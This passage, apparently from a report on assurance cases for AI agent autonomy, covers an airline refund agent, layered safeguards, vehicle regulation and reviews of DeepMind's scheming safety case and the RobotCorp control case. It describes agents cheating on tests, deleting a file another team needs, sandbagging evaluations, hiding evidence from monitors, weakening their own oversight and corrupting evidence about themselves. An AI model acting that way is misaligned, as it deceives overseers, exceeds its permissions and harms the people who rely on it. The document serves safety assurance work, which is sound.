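Cheating also differs from harm. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent is asked to free up space in a shared store of software files and deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using. In real use the other team would lose time, whereas an agent that looks up the answer to a test question may harm nobody. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, only 6% of which concern this kind of cheating. A language model graded the harm as negligible in 40.7% of all the complaints and severe in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports,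 and people probably report dramatic incidents more often, so these percentages don't show how often agents cause harm per task.

An agent can also do harm without cheating, for example by misreading a fare rule. Still, a high cheating rate counts against giving it autonomy. The headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) expresses the worry that the habit will carry over to higher-stakes settings. Gray Swan's averages don't test that directly. But an assurance case that relies on the agent respecting a limit has little support if the agent regularly ignores limits elsewhere.

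### Combining layers of safeguards

Several safeguards together may support a stronger claim than the model alone. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers. The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the organisation's rules before the agent acts. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the operational design domain. The functional layer controls each action as it happens. For the refund agent, the layers might be a policy check on the proposed refund, the monitor that counts cases and versions, and the gateway.

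Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that each layer does its job on a given task. The task counts as safe only if all three do. The simplest bound, B1, is

Pr(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

or zero if the sum is negative. It holds because the chance that at least one layer fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. If each layer works 99% of the time, the three failure chances add up to at most 3%, so the task is safe with a probability of at least 0.97. The bound doesn't assume that the layers fail independently.

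If each task is safe with a probability of 0.97, the probability that 100 independent tasks are all safe is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. For this bound to give 95%, each layer could fail in only about 1 task in 5,800. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 17,500 trials per layer without a failure.

A more informative form, B4, follows the order in which the layers act:

Pr(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

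Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer works on plans the user layer has handled correctly, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer works when both earlier layers have worked. The formula is exact, again without assuming independence. It accounts for the benefit when an early layer removes plans that later layers would have handled badly. In an example with a care-home robot, Bensalem and colleagues get 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857, while B1 gives 0.77. They chose the inputs for illustration, and estimating the conditional probabilities for a real agent is an open problem.

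They also print an intermediate formula, B2, which adds to B1 the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. B2 doesn't subtract the probability that all three fail together, so it can be too high. It is therefore not a lower bound, although they call it one, and a safety claim should not rest on it. In their own example, B2 gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same failure rates gives 0.826.

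Each layer guards against a different danger, so the other layers can't make up for a weak one. If the robot's operational layer works only 75% of the time, B1 falls to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 99% raises it only to 0.73.

Backup layers each have a chance to stop the same error. Suppose one agent checks another's refunds, and each misses 1 error in 100. If they miss errors independently, only 1 error in 10,000 gets past both. But if both run on the same language model, they may misread the same sentence, and up to 1 in 100 could get past both. Testing the two together measures the joint rate directly, but by the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 wrong refunds, each caught by at least one of the agents.

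In the three-layer design, layers that share a model may tend to fail on the same tasks. Fewer tasks would then have any failure, so B1 is still valid but may be too pessimistic. However, the failures that remain are worse, because a single misleading prompt can disable every layer at once. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers, but warn that leading models share much of their training data. They also suggest basing the functional layer on a model of the robot's movements that shares no parameters with the language model. The airline's equivalent is a gateway that uses no language model.

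### Why tests of a black box are not enough

Because of these limits, Bloomfield and Rushby would surround a machine-learning model with simpler guards. Engineers make up for short tests of conventional software by understanding why the design works. With a model, they have little to go on beyond its past behaviour, and behavioural tests alone can't support a claim that a dangerous failure is extremely rare.

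The alternative is to make the model itself more trustworthy, through training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails, and to claim credit for this in the assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and many systems will need some of each. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that it should shift back.

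A simple safeguard can greatly reduce the testing that the refund agent needs. Without the gateway's limit, a single error could cost thousands of euros, so the airline might want to show that the agent makes such an error in fewer than 1 case in a million. That would take 3 million clean cases. With unapproved payments capped at 50 euros, the airline can tolerate 1 wrong payment in 100 cases, and several hundred tests can support a claim that the agent meets that limit. The cap is a few lines of code. An engineer can learn more about the gateway by reading those lines and testing them at 50.00 and 50.01 euros than by running another 500 random refunds.

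The safeguard has to be independent as well as simple. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) gives an example of a defence-in-depth requirement, which is that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe. If the gateway took the refund limit from the agent's message, a single misreading by the agent would make both of them fail. A gateway that checks payments against the fare-rule database doesn't depend on the agent's reading, but an error in the database could still make both fail, because the agent uses it too. The fixed cap of 50 euros depends on neither the agent's reading nor the database.

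This approach needs a clear definition of failure, which not every hazard has. A program can block a message that contains another passenger's name or booking number, but it can't reliably recognise that "the family in row 12 is flying to a funeral" gives away something private. For messages like that, the airline has to keep a clerk in the process or claim no more than its tests support.

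## How a level is granted, raised and withdrawn

Tests can't rule out rare mistakes, so whoever approves an agent's autonomy has to decide on incomplete evidence and be ready to reverse the decision. Regulators of automated vehicles have the same problem. Their newest rules require a safety case before a vehicle goes on the road and reports once it is in use, and they let an authority withdraw approval. Few agents are subject to comparable rules, but an organisation can set up similar steps for itself.

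### Approval of automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. It issued the same requirements under two treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. It was formally established that day, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country still has to decide whether to write it into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

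Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

The manufacturer writes the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that the case must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors inspect these procedures. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles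 and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026) describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends.

The rules contain few numerical limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the Forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A lot therefore depends on who reviews the safety case. In the European Union, an authority examines and approves a vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, and can later withdraw the approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in later. Consumer Reports warns that American safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent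 evaluates them.

Regulators are already working on gaps in the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers from an October meeting, and two of the problems they raise would be familiar to an airline with a refund agent:

- Britain considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This could avoid repeated audits, but a supplier might withhold information, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible. An airline that buys its language model has the same difficulty.
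- Japan raised the case of a single AI model that does the whole driving task. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decision or trace the cause of an accident.

Another British paper found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that no assessment covers, and assessments that match no requirement.

Britain's own scheme assigns the roles more explicitly. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State authorises a vehicle, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity remains responsible for it as long as it is in use. The authorisation can carry conditions. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, gives the example of a vehicle that may drive itself only on motorways in daylight. The Secretary of State can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but under the ordinary procedure must first give reasons and consider the company's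 reply. A suspension may last for a fixed period or indefinitely.

The Act also requires that a varied authorisation be one the Secretary of State could grant as a new authorisation. This is a useful rule for agents too, because a series of small changes can produce a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

Most of the British scheme is not yet running. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, only in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government's consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September.

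### Indicators that a claim has become false

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, first appeared in 2020. It calls for a safety case written by the developer, a review by an independent assessor, and a plan to monitor whether the case remains true. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, explain how the standard's safety performance indicators provide this monitoring. The evidence supporting a claim mostly comes from before approval. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold suggests that the claim is false.

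Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened or nearly happened, such as crashes and near hits. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come earlier, such as sensor faults. For the refund agent, with invented thresholds, a few indicators might be:

| Claim in the assurance case | Indicator | Type | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway blocks every unapproved refund above 50 euros | Such refunds in the bank's records | Lagging | 1 |
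| At most 1 case in 100 leads to a wrong payment | Wrong payments in a weekly audit of 100 | Lagging | 4 |
| The agent can read the whole booking | Payments on bookings with an empty field | Leading | 1 |

Wagner and Carlan propose responding to a crossed threshold by looking for the cause and correcting the system or the argument, with the whole fleet grounded in the meantime if necessary. UL 4600 doesn't give any authority the power to ground a fleet, so the operator has to do it unless a regulator intervenes.

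They recommend that every indicator be within its threshold when a vehicle enters service, but accept that confidence will be low then because there is little data. They also reject the argument that a developer may start with low standards because later updates will fix the bugs. Software companies often work this way, and it is tempting to do the same with agents because a new model is usually only months away.

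### Guidance and law for agents

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to deploy them in phases, gradually increasing their access and autonomy. Organisations should evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand their scope and when to roll back their autonomy after failures. The organisation, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

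This is sensible advice, but the agencies don't specify what evidence would justify the next phase. They acknowledge that existing evaluations are immature and can miss critical security problems. It isn't clear whether their restriction to low-risk tasks would allow a refund agent. Its payments are small but hard to recall, and the agencies want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse.

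The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, added interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs. It also advises them to name the people responsible for the system, be able to halt it immediately, regularly reassess whether its autonomy is still proportionate, and not rely only on safeguards built into the model. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance. Both documents are recommendations, so neither agency can suspend an agent for ignoring them.

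Some AI laws require documents that resemble a safety case, but mostly for powerful models rather than for an agent in a particular job. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model that comes close to a safety case. The report must give reasons why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

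The Act imposes separate duties, including risk management and human oversight, on high-risk uses such as assessing people's credit. The EU has postponed these duties, and they probably wouldn't cover an ordinary refund agent. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. None of these duties would require the airline to justify running its refund agent at L5.

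### Recording a grant

The airline therefore has to write its own rules. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) offers a simple format for recording such decisions, meant for security teams, such as one whose agent deletes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. Zeltser cites a survey in which only 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy. Without a record, a team has to work out from tool settings and people's memories what its agents may do.

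The matrix has one row per workflow and records five decisions. Here is a row for small refunds, with invented entries:

| Decision | Entry for refunds of up to 50 euros |
|---|---|
| Autonomy, for each kind of action | Reads bookings and pays refunds at L5; sends messages about illness or bereavement at L4 |
| Accountable person | The head of customer refunds |
| Gate, where a person can approve, override or roll back | A clerk checks a sample after every 200 payments |
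| Residual risk, and the safeguard that limits it | Up to 10,000 euros in wrong payments between checks; the gateway allows one unapproved payment per booking |
| Re-evaluation trigger and expiry date | Any change of model, instructions, tools or data; any incident; 31 March 2027 |

Zeltser uses a different five-level scale, starting at L0, but the columns work equally well with the levels used here. Setting autonomy separately for each kind of action is especially useful because the same agent may be trustworthy enough to make a payment but not to write a letter of condolence.

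The matrix records the decision but has no column for the evidence that made L5 acceptable, so a later manager could renew the row without knowing why L5 was accepted. The airline could fix this by adding a link to its assurance case.

### A staged grant for the refund agent

Suppose the airline starts by giving the agent no autonomy and decides in advance what evidence each step requires. The figures are again invented, except for the sample size of 480. An earlier calculation showed that about 470 cases with at most one error support a claim of at most 1 error in 100, and 480 is a convenient number just above that.

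| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Propose refunds that the clerks don't see while they handle the cases themselves | At most 1 wrong proposal in 480, checked against the fare rules |
| L4 | Propose refunds that a clerk approves or refuses | At most 1 wrong proposal in a random sample of 480, checked by somebody other than the approving clerk; tests of the gateway's limits |
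| L5 trial | Pay up to 50 euros without approval, with a clerk checking every payment afterwards in batches of 20 | At most 1 wrong payment in 480; a drill in which the airline returns the agent to L4 within an hour |
| L5 | The same, with a clerk checking 10 payments out of every 200 | Renewal after three months on fresh evidence |

The trial takes 24 batches, and the airline can lose at most 1,000 euros on each before a clerk checks it. The main advantage of a separate trial is that the airline can observe the agent at L5 while the possible loss is still small.

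The airline should set the number of cases and the passing mark before each stage begins. If the agent fails, the airline may repair it and try again, but the count restarts from zero. The assurance case should mention the failed attempt, because an agent that passes on its tenth attempt may have been lucky.

These stages cover only wrong payments. Gathering evidence on a rarer and more serious hazard, such as sending a medical certificate to a stranger, would take tens of thousands of cases. The airline is unlikely to collect that many before the model changes, so it would do better to keep those messages at L4 than to wait for the evidence.

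### Why a clean record at L4 is weak evidence for L5

The trial is still needed, even though the agent has handled thousands of refunds at L4 and hardly any went wrong. Those payments went through the clerks first, so the record only shows how well the agent works with the clerks, whom the airline is about to remove.

The more wrong refunds the clerks stop, the less we can learn about the agent from a clean payment record. Suppose a careful agent proposes a wrong refund in 1 case out of 1,000, a careless agent does so in 1 out of 50, and the clerks stop 99% of wrong refunds. Over 1,000 cases, the careful agent has about a 99% chance of a record with no wrong payments, and the careless agent still has about an 82% chance. The clean record therefore scores only about 0.09 on the scale introduced earlier for judging evidence.

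The agent's proposals are much more informative. In the same 1,000 cases, the careful agent would propose about one wrong refund and the careless one about 20. The airline should therefore save each proposal before a clerk sees it, and count errors in the saved proposals.

Counting refusals underestimates the agent's errors, because clerks miss some. Suppose clerks correctly refuse 30 refunds in 2,000 cases. If they also refuse three-quarters of the wrong refunds that the airline plants as a test, the agent probably proposed about 40 wrong refunds. If they catch only 7 of every 16 planted errors, as in the earlier trial, it proposed about 69. The true number is higher if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The table above therefore includes a check of a random sample by somebody else.

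Even a complete log of proposals at L4 can't reveal every problem that could arise at L5. Passengers at L4 have little reason to share a wording that fools the agent, because a clerk usually refuses the refund anyway. Some errors also appear only after the agent acts. For example, the agent that repeated a payment because the gateway was slow could not have done so while a clerk had to approve each payment.

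An L4 record is still worth collecting, because many wrong proposals are a good reason to refuse L5. But a good record should only qualify the agent for the L5 trial.

### What voids a grant

Like an autonomy certificate, a grant covers only a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the airline needs to list the events that end it. Returning to L4 should be automatic where possible. The six cyber agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Raising the level again should require a person's decision and new evidence.

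| Event | Immediate response | What L5 requires afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or changed instructions | L4 before the change goes live | A repeat of the L5 trial |
| New tool | The gateway rejects calls from the tool | A hazard analysis of the tool, then a trial that includes it |
| New data source, such as passengers' attachments | L4 for cases that use it | Tests with instructions hidden in the data |
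| Incident, or an indicator over its threshold | L4, and a check of every payment since the last clean batch | A known cause, a repair and a revised argument |
| Expiry date | L4 | A new sample and a new signature |

A scenario in the agencies' guidance shows why the list has to cover more than the model. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. The original permissions may have been reasonable when granted, but nobody had a reason to review them again.

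An expiry date covers changes that nobody put on the list. Passengers may gradually change how they write, or the airline may sell a new type of ticket that happens to fit the agent's domain. The date works only if renewal requires new evidence, because a grant that the head of refunds can renew by clicking a button is permanent in practice.

Frequent model updates make all this expensive. An airline could ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed the trial. One of the October papers on vehicles, from the Netherlands, proposes regulating how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its AI instead of reapproving every model update. This would save a lot of work, but a sound process is weaker evidence about a language model than about conventional software, since even a careful supplier can't fully predict how a new version will behave at a refund desk.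 A reasonable compromise would be to agree in advance on a shorter trial for updates, and use it only while earlier updates have caused no surprises.

The airline also has to stay able to withdraw L5. Returning to L4 could mean 2,000 approvals a week, or 100 hours of work at three minutes each. If the airline dismissed the clerks who handled approvals once it had granted L5, managers would be under pressure to explain an alarm away, or the remaining clerks would have to approve refunds without reading them. The airline could keep enough trained staff, or accept that withdrawing L5 would slow refunds and include that delay in its assurance case.

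### Monitoring needs its own evidence

A staged grant assumes that the airline will notice when something goes wrong. The airline should argue for this assumption as it would for any other claim. It could state the claim as "if the agent's error rate rises to 5%, the airline will find out within a week and return the agent to L4."

The claim is too strong for the weekly audit in the table of indicators to support, even if the clerk recognises every wrong payment. The clerk checks 100 payments and raises an alarm if four or more are wrong. If errors are independent, the alarm goes off in about 2% of weeks when the true error rate is at its limit of 1%, and in about 74% of weeks when the rate is 5%. False alarms are therefore rare, but about one time in four, the first week after a rise to 5% passes without an alarm.

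If the clerk recognises only 7 of 16 wrong payments, the chance of an alarm falls to about 18% a week. The airline would typically overpay for more than a month before anyone reacted. It could plant known errors in the audit too, and use a separate program to recalculate the refunds. A larger sample would also help, but not if the same clerk has to check it in the same time.

Leading indicators also need evidence connecting them to the harm they are meant to warn of. The European Commission tested two indicators for vehicles on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is a good result, but it doesn't yet show that a fleet whose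 indicator gets worse this month will have more crashes next month. Nobody has comparable records for refund agents, so the airline would have to compare its own leading indicators with the wrong payments it later finds.

The airline also needs to know how many payments the agent made, because 12 errors in 400 payments is a much higher error rate than 12 in 20,000. Consumer Reports makes the same point about crashes and wants companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove.

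Evidence about monitoring can also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so a monitor that worked on the previous model may miss more on the next. Both the monitor and the agent should therefore be retested when the model changes. For refunds, the airline can avoid part of this problem by relying on bank records and the gateway's log, which show where the money went regardless of how the model reached its decision.

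## What published safety cases for AI models show

The airline's assurance case is invented, so nobody has tried to break it. Two published cases for AI models show what safety engineers find when they check such an argument line by line. Google DeepMind published the first, about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, in May 2025, and six outside reviewers criticised it in April 2026. Two of those reviewers helped write the second, which appeared in August 2026 and concerns a coding agent at a fictional robotics company.

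### An argument from missing abilities

DeepMind's case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Researchers call this an inability argument, whereas a control argument relies on safeguards around the model. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had good goals, which would have been much harder.

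The outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, sets out the structure. In simplified form:

- Top claim: Even if the model is misaligned, it cannot cause severe harm in its deployment.
  - Branch 1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
    - It needs the stealth because ordinary oversight stops people who lack it, and the same oversight will work as well on AI. (Evidence: "threat modelling and examples")
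    - It needs the awareness. (Evidence: expert consensus)
  - Branch 2: The model does not have both.
    - It lacks the stealth. (Evidence: five tests, with people's results for comparison)
    - It lacks the awareness. (Evidence: eleven tests)

Stealth is an agent's ability to act without its overseers noticing. Situational awareness is its ability to know, use and look for facts about itself and its deployment. In a typical test, an agent can finish its task only if it realises that a configuration file is restricting it and changes the file.

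If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. The reviewers first had trouble working out what the top claim meant, then challenged both branches of the argument.

### An unclear system and a high criticality

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

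The reviewers could not tell which decision the case was meant to support. Google DeepMind cited it in the model's public documentation, which suggests that it played a part in the release. But the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting that risk, so the case may have been only research. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was never meant to support one.

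DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either. The reviewers chose their own threshold of a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

A bigger problem was that the system boundary was unclear. "The model" could mean the language model alone or include its memory, its tools and the software that runs it as an agent. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers drew their own diagram of the system with eleven components, of which DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other components can add abilities that the model lacks. For example, an agent's memory can collect facts about its deployment over many sessions, and software that chains many harmless-looking steps can get past a monitor that checks each step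 by itself.

DeepMind had also not analysed how critical the system was, so the reviewers did, using three factors from the car industry. Severity was high because the safety case is about severe harm. Exposure was substantial even if only DeepMind used the model, and higher if all of Google did. Controllability was doubtful because scheming is covert by definition. A car maker with a similar result would have to meet the strictest requirements, including a formal hazard analysis and numerical risk targets, neither of which DeepMind had published.

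### Accidents that needed no stealth

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused great harm without being unusually stealthy. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single change passed the company's normal controls and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

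Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument concerns deliberate sabotage, but if an accidental fault can get through, a deliberate one that looks like an accident probably can too. The reviewers also briefly mention the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's hidden bets cost billions of euros. This seems the closest parallel because the trader acted deliberately. DeepMind could still reply that its controls are stricter than those of these companies, but it would then have to describe them.

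Branch 1 had little direct evidence. Under "threat modelling and examples", the reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees. The sources cited for expert consensus support the weaker claim that some awareness is necessary for deliberate scheming. One of them also describes harmful failures that don't require awareness.

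The reviewers worked out several such failures themselves. In one, a researcher sets up a test environment and mistakenly gives the agent a privileged account and open internet access. The misconfigured tests behind Anthropic's break-ins are a real example.

### What the tests showed

The reviewers compared likelihoods, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, to rate how strongly the tests supported each claim. They used words instead of numbers because the probabilities would have been guesses.

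| Claim | Support for it: stealth | Support for it: situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability in question | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of the configuration-file task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. All eleven took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over time.

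Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to do something subversive and then hide the evidence. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. A test of whether models could steer people towards a bad decision gave weak evidence against the claim, since the models succeeded without detection 35 to 56% of the time.

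The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them think more carefully, but that the resulting ratings were not directly useful.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, in which they argued that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm. They did not argue that the model would cause such harm.

- **Evaluations.** DeepMind took no measures against sandbagging, so the results show only the least that the model can do. A model that is aware enough to recognise a test could fail it on purpose and appear to lack awareness. The reviewers also cite Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to relying on behavioural tests alone.
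- **Human oversight.** DeepMind assumed that oversight designed for employees would work as well on AI, but did not specify who reviews what or how fast anyone can intervene. An AI system works faster than a person, can produce more than anyone can read, and runs in many copies with the same faults. If it also helps to write the monitoring software, it can weaken its own oversight.
- **Evidence about the product only.** A test result for one version does not automatically apply to the next. It also doesn't show that the test software was sound or that the company will maintain its oversight under commercial pressure. Other safety-critical industries therefore require evidence about the developer's procedures and organisation as well.

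The point about sandbagging is the hardest to answer because it applies to every inability argument based on behaviour. The third counter-case may be the easiest to answer, since DeepMind may have suitable procedures that it hasn't published.

### Praise, limits and DeepMind's response

The reviewers praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests and releasing those tests to the public. They found DeepMind unusually open about the case's weaknesses. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. They think the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

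Their review has limits too. Some of the team had never worked on a safety case before. They wrote one round of criticism, without the usual exchange between reviewer and developer, and had to guess at anything DeepMind had not published. They also left some early doubts undeveloped, including that the case addresses only whether the model can scheme, not how likely it is to try.

DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly, though it has changed its framework. Its *Frontier safety* page dates version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* to 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. That version has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises the level's definition as vague and says it isn't clear which tests would show that a model has reached it.

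### The RobotCorp case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked at the problem from the customer's side in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Their imaginary company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. For 12 weeks, a team of four played the engineers who write the safety case and the managers who rely on it.

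Barrett and colleagues had hoped to use DeepMind's case as a component of their own, but it did not fit. The reviewers had taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept losses above $10 million. DeepMind had also relied on its internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's inability case was therefore really a control case.

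RobotCorp's own top claim is that, over three months, the agent will cause unacceptable harm with a probability below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, counted over the whole life of the robots. The team divided this allowance among the possible causes:

- All causes: 1 in 10,000
  - Human malice: 1 in 20,000 (left to a separate safety case)
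  - No human malice: 1 in 20,000
    - The agent's mistakes: 1 in 40,000 (left to a separate safety case)
    - The agent's scheming: 1 in 40,000
      - Through the robots' software: 1 in 40,000
      - Through RobotCorp's other systems, such as finance: "acceptable", with no figure

The sums work until the last step, where the risk from the robots' software takes up the whole allowance for scheming and leaves none for the other systems. If those systems added a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total would rise to about 1 in 9,100 and the top claim would be false. Three-quarters of the total allowance also depends on safety cases that were outside the project. Barrett and colleagues also list as a weakness that nobody derived the target of 1 in 10,000 from anything.

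### Controls without evidence

The case has three lines of defence against sabotage in the robots' software. One is DeepMind's inability argument, which the team kept for extra confidence but expects to delete. Another is a set of physical safeguards: limits on the robot's output that no code can override, safety settings that the agent can't change, and a monitor that doesn't depend on the agent's software. The third is a set of checks on the code:

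| Control | Main doubt | Evidence still to be gathered |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks any code that doesn't match an approved requirement | The requirement may itself be wrong | How much unapproved code gets through |
| Several different tools check the code, where the agent can't alter them | The tools may all miss the same faults | How far their blind spots overlap |
| A program searches the agent's whole history for attacks split across several changes | Nobody has used such a control before, so there is no established target | Results on planted attacks spread over two to five changes |
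| Two people review each safety-relevant change without first seeing the agent's explanation | A well-hidden fault may get past both | A trial of reviewers with and without the explanation |
| If the company confirms scheming, it suspends the agent and quarantines its recent code | Harmful code may already be in the build | A drill that measures speed, completeness and false alarms |

The team designed these checks for an agent that codes as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. The checks must catch at least a share E of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. This requirement replaces DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people. It is a clear improvement because the company can measure E, and no measurement could have refuted the old assumption.

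Nobody has set a value for E, but a rough calculation suggests how demanding it could be. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once in the three months, and the physical safeguards fail to stop the resulting harm 1 time in 100. If the two defences fail independently, the checks may miss at most 1 attempt in 400, since 1/100 × 1/400 = 1/40,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,200 planted attempts without a miss. If the agent instead makes ten attempts, the checks may miss at most 1 in 4,000, and the test needs about 12,000 planted attempts. Each one should also be as clever as the best reviewer could make it, so a test of that size would be very expensive.

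The team's table lists 18 defeaters. The team marked only one as settled, because they had withdrawn the step it applied to. Two serious ones concern the controls: the agent may act faster than anyone can respond, and one fault may disable several controls at once. Another is that employees may change how they work as they get used to the agent, which evidence gathered beforehand cannot rule out.

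An agent inside the company could also corrupt the evidence about itself. For example, the tests it writes might later count as evidence that its code is safe. The team therefore does not count anything the agent writes as evidence until someone has independently confirmed it, and bars the agent from building the tools that check its code. A policy also forbids the agent from touching the safety case, but no software enforces this yet.

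### A case for more work instead of deployment

The case could not support deployment because almost all the evidence on the controls was missing, so Barrett and colleagues changed the decision it was meant to support. RobotCorp's head of product development now has to decide only whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence. To support that decision, the case needs to show that a deployment case could succeed if the controls work as hoped. The company can also easily reverse the decision by stopping the work at any time.

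Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, even for this smaller decision, nobody compared the cost of the controls and the evidence with the time the agent would save. If 12,000 planted attacks cost more than the programmers' time saved is worth, RobotCorp should stop, however good the argument is.

The trial's main finding was that examining the argument changed the plan. The team began with an agent for general use throughout the company and ended with one for product developers only, inside a system with many more controls. The team also compared the case with British guidance on disloyal employees and found risks it had missed, such as an agent that manipulates staff or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

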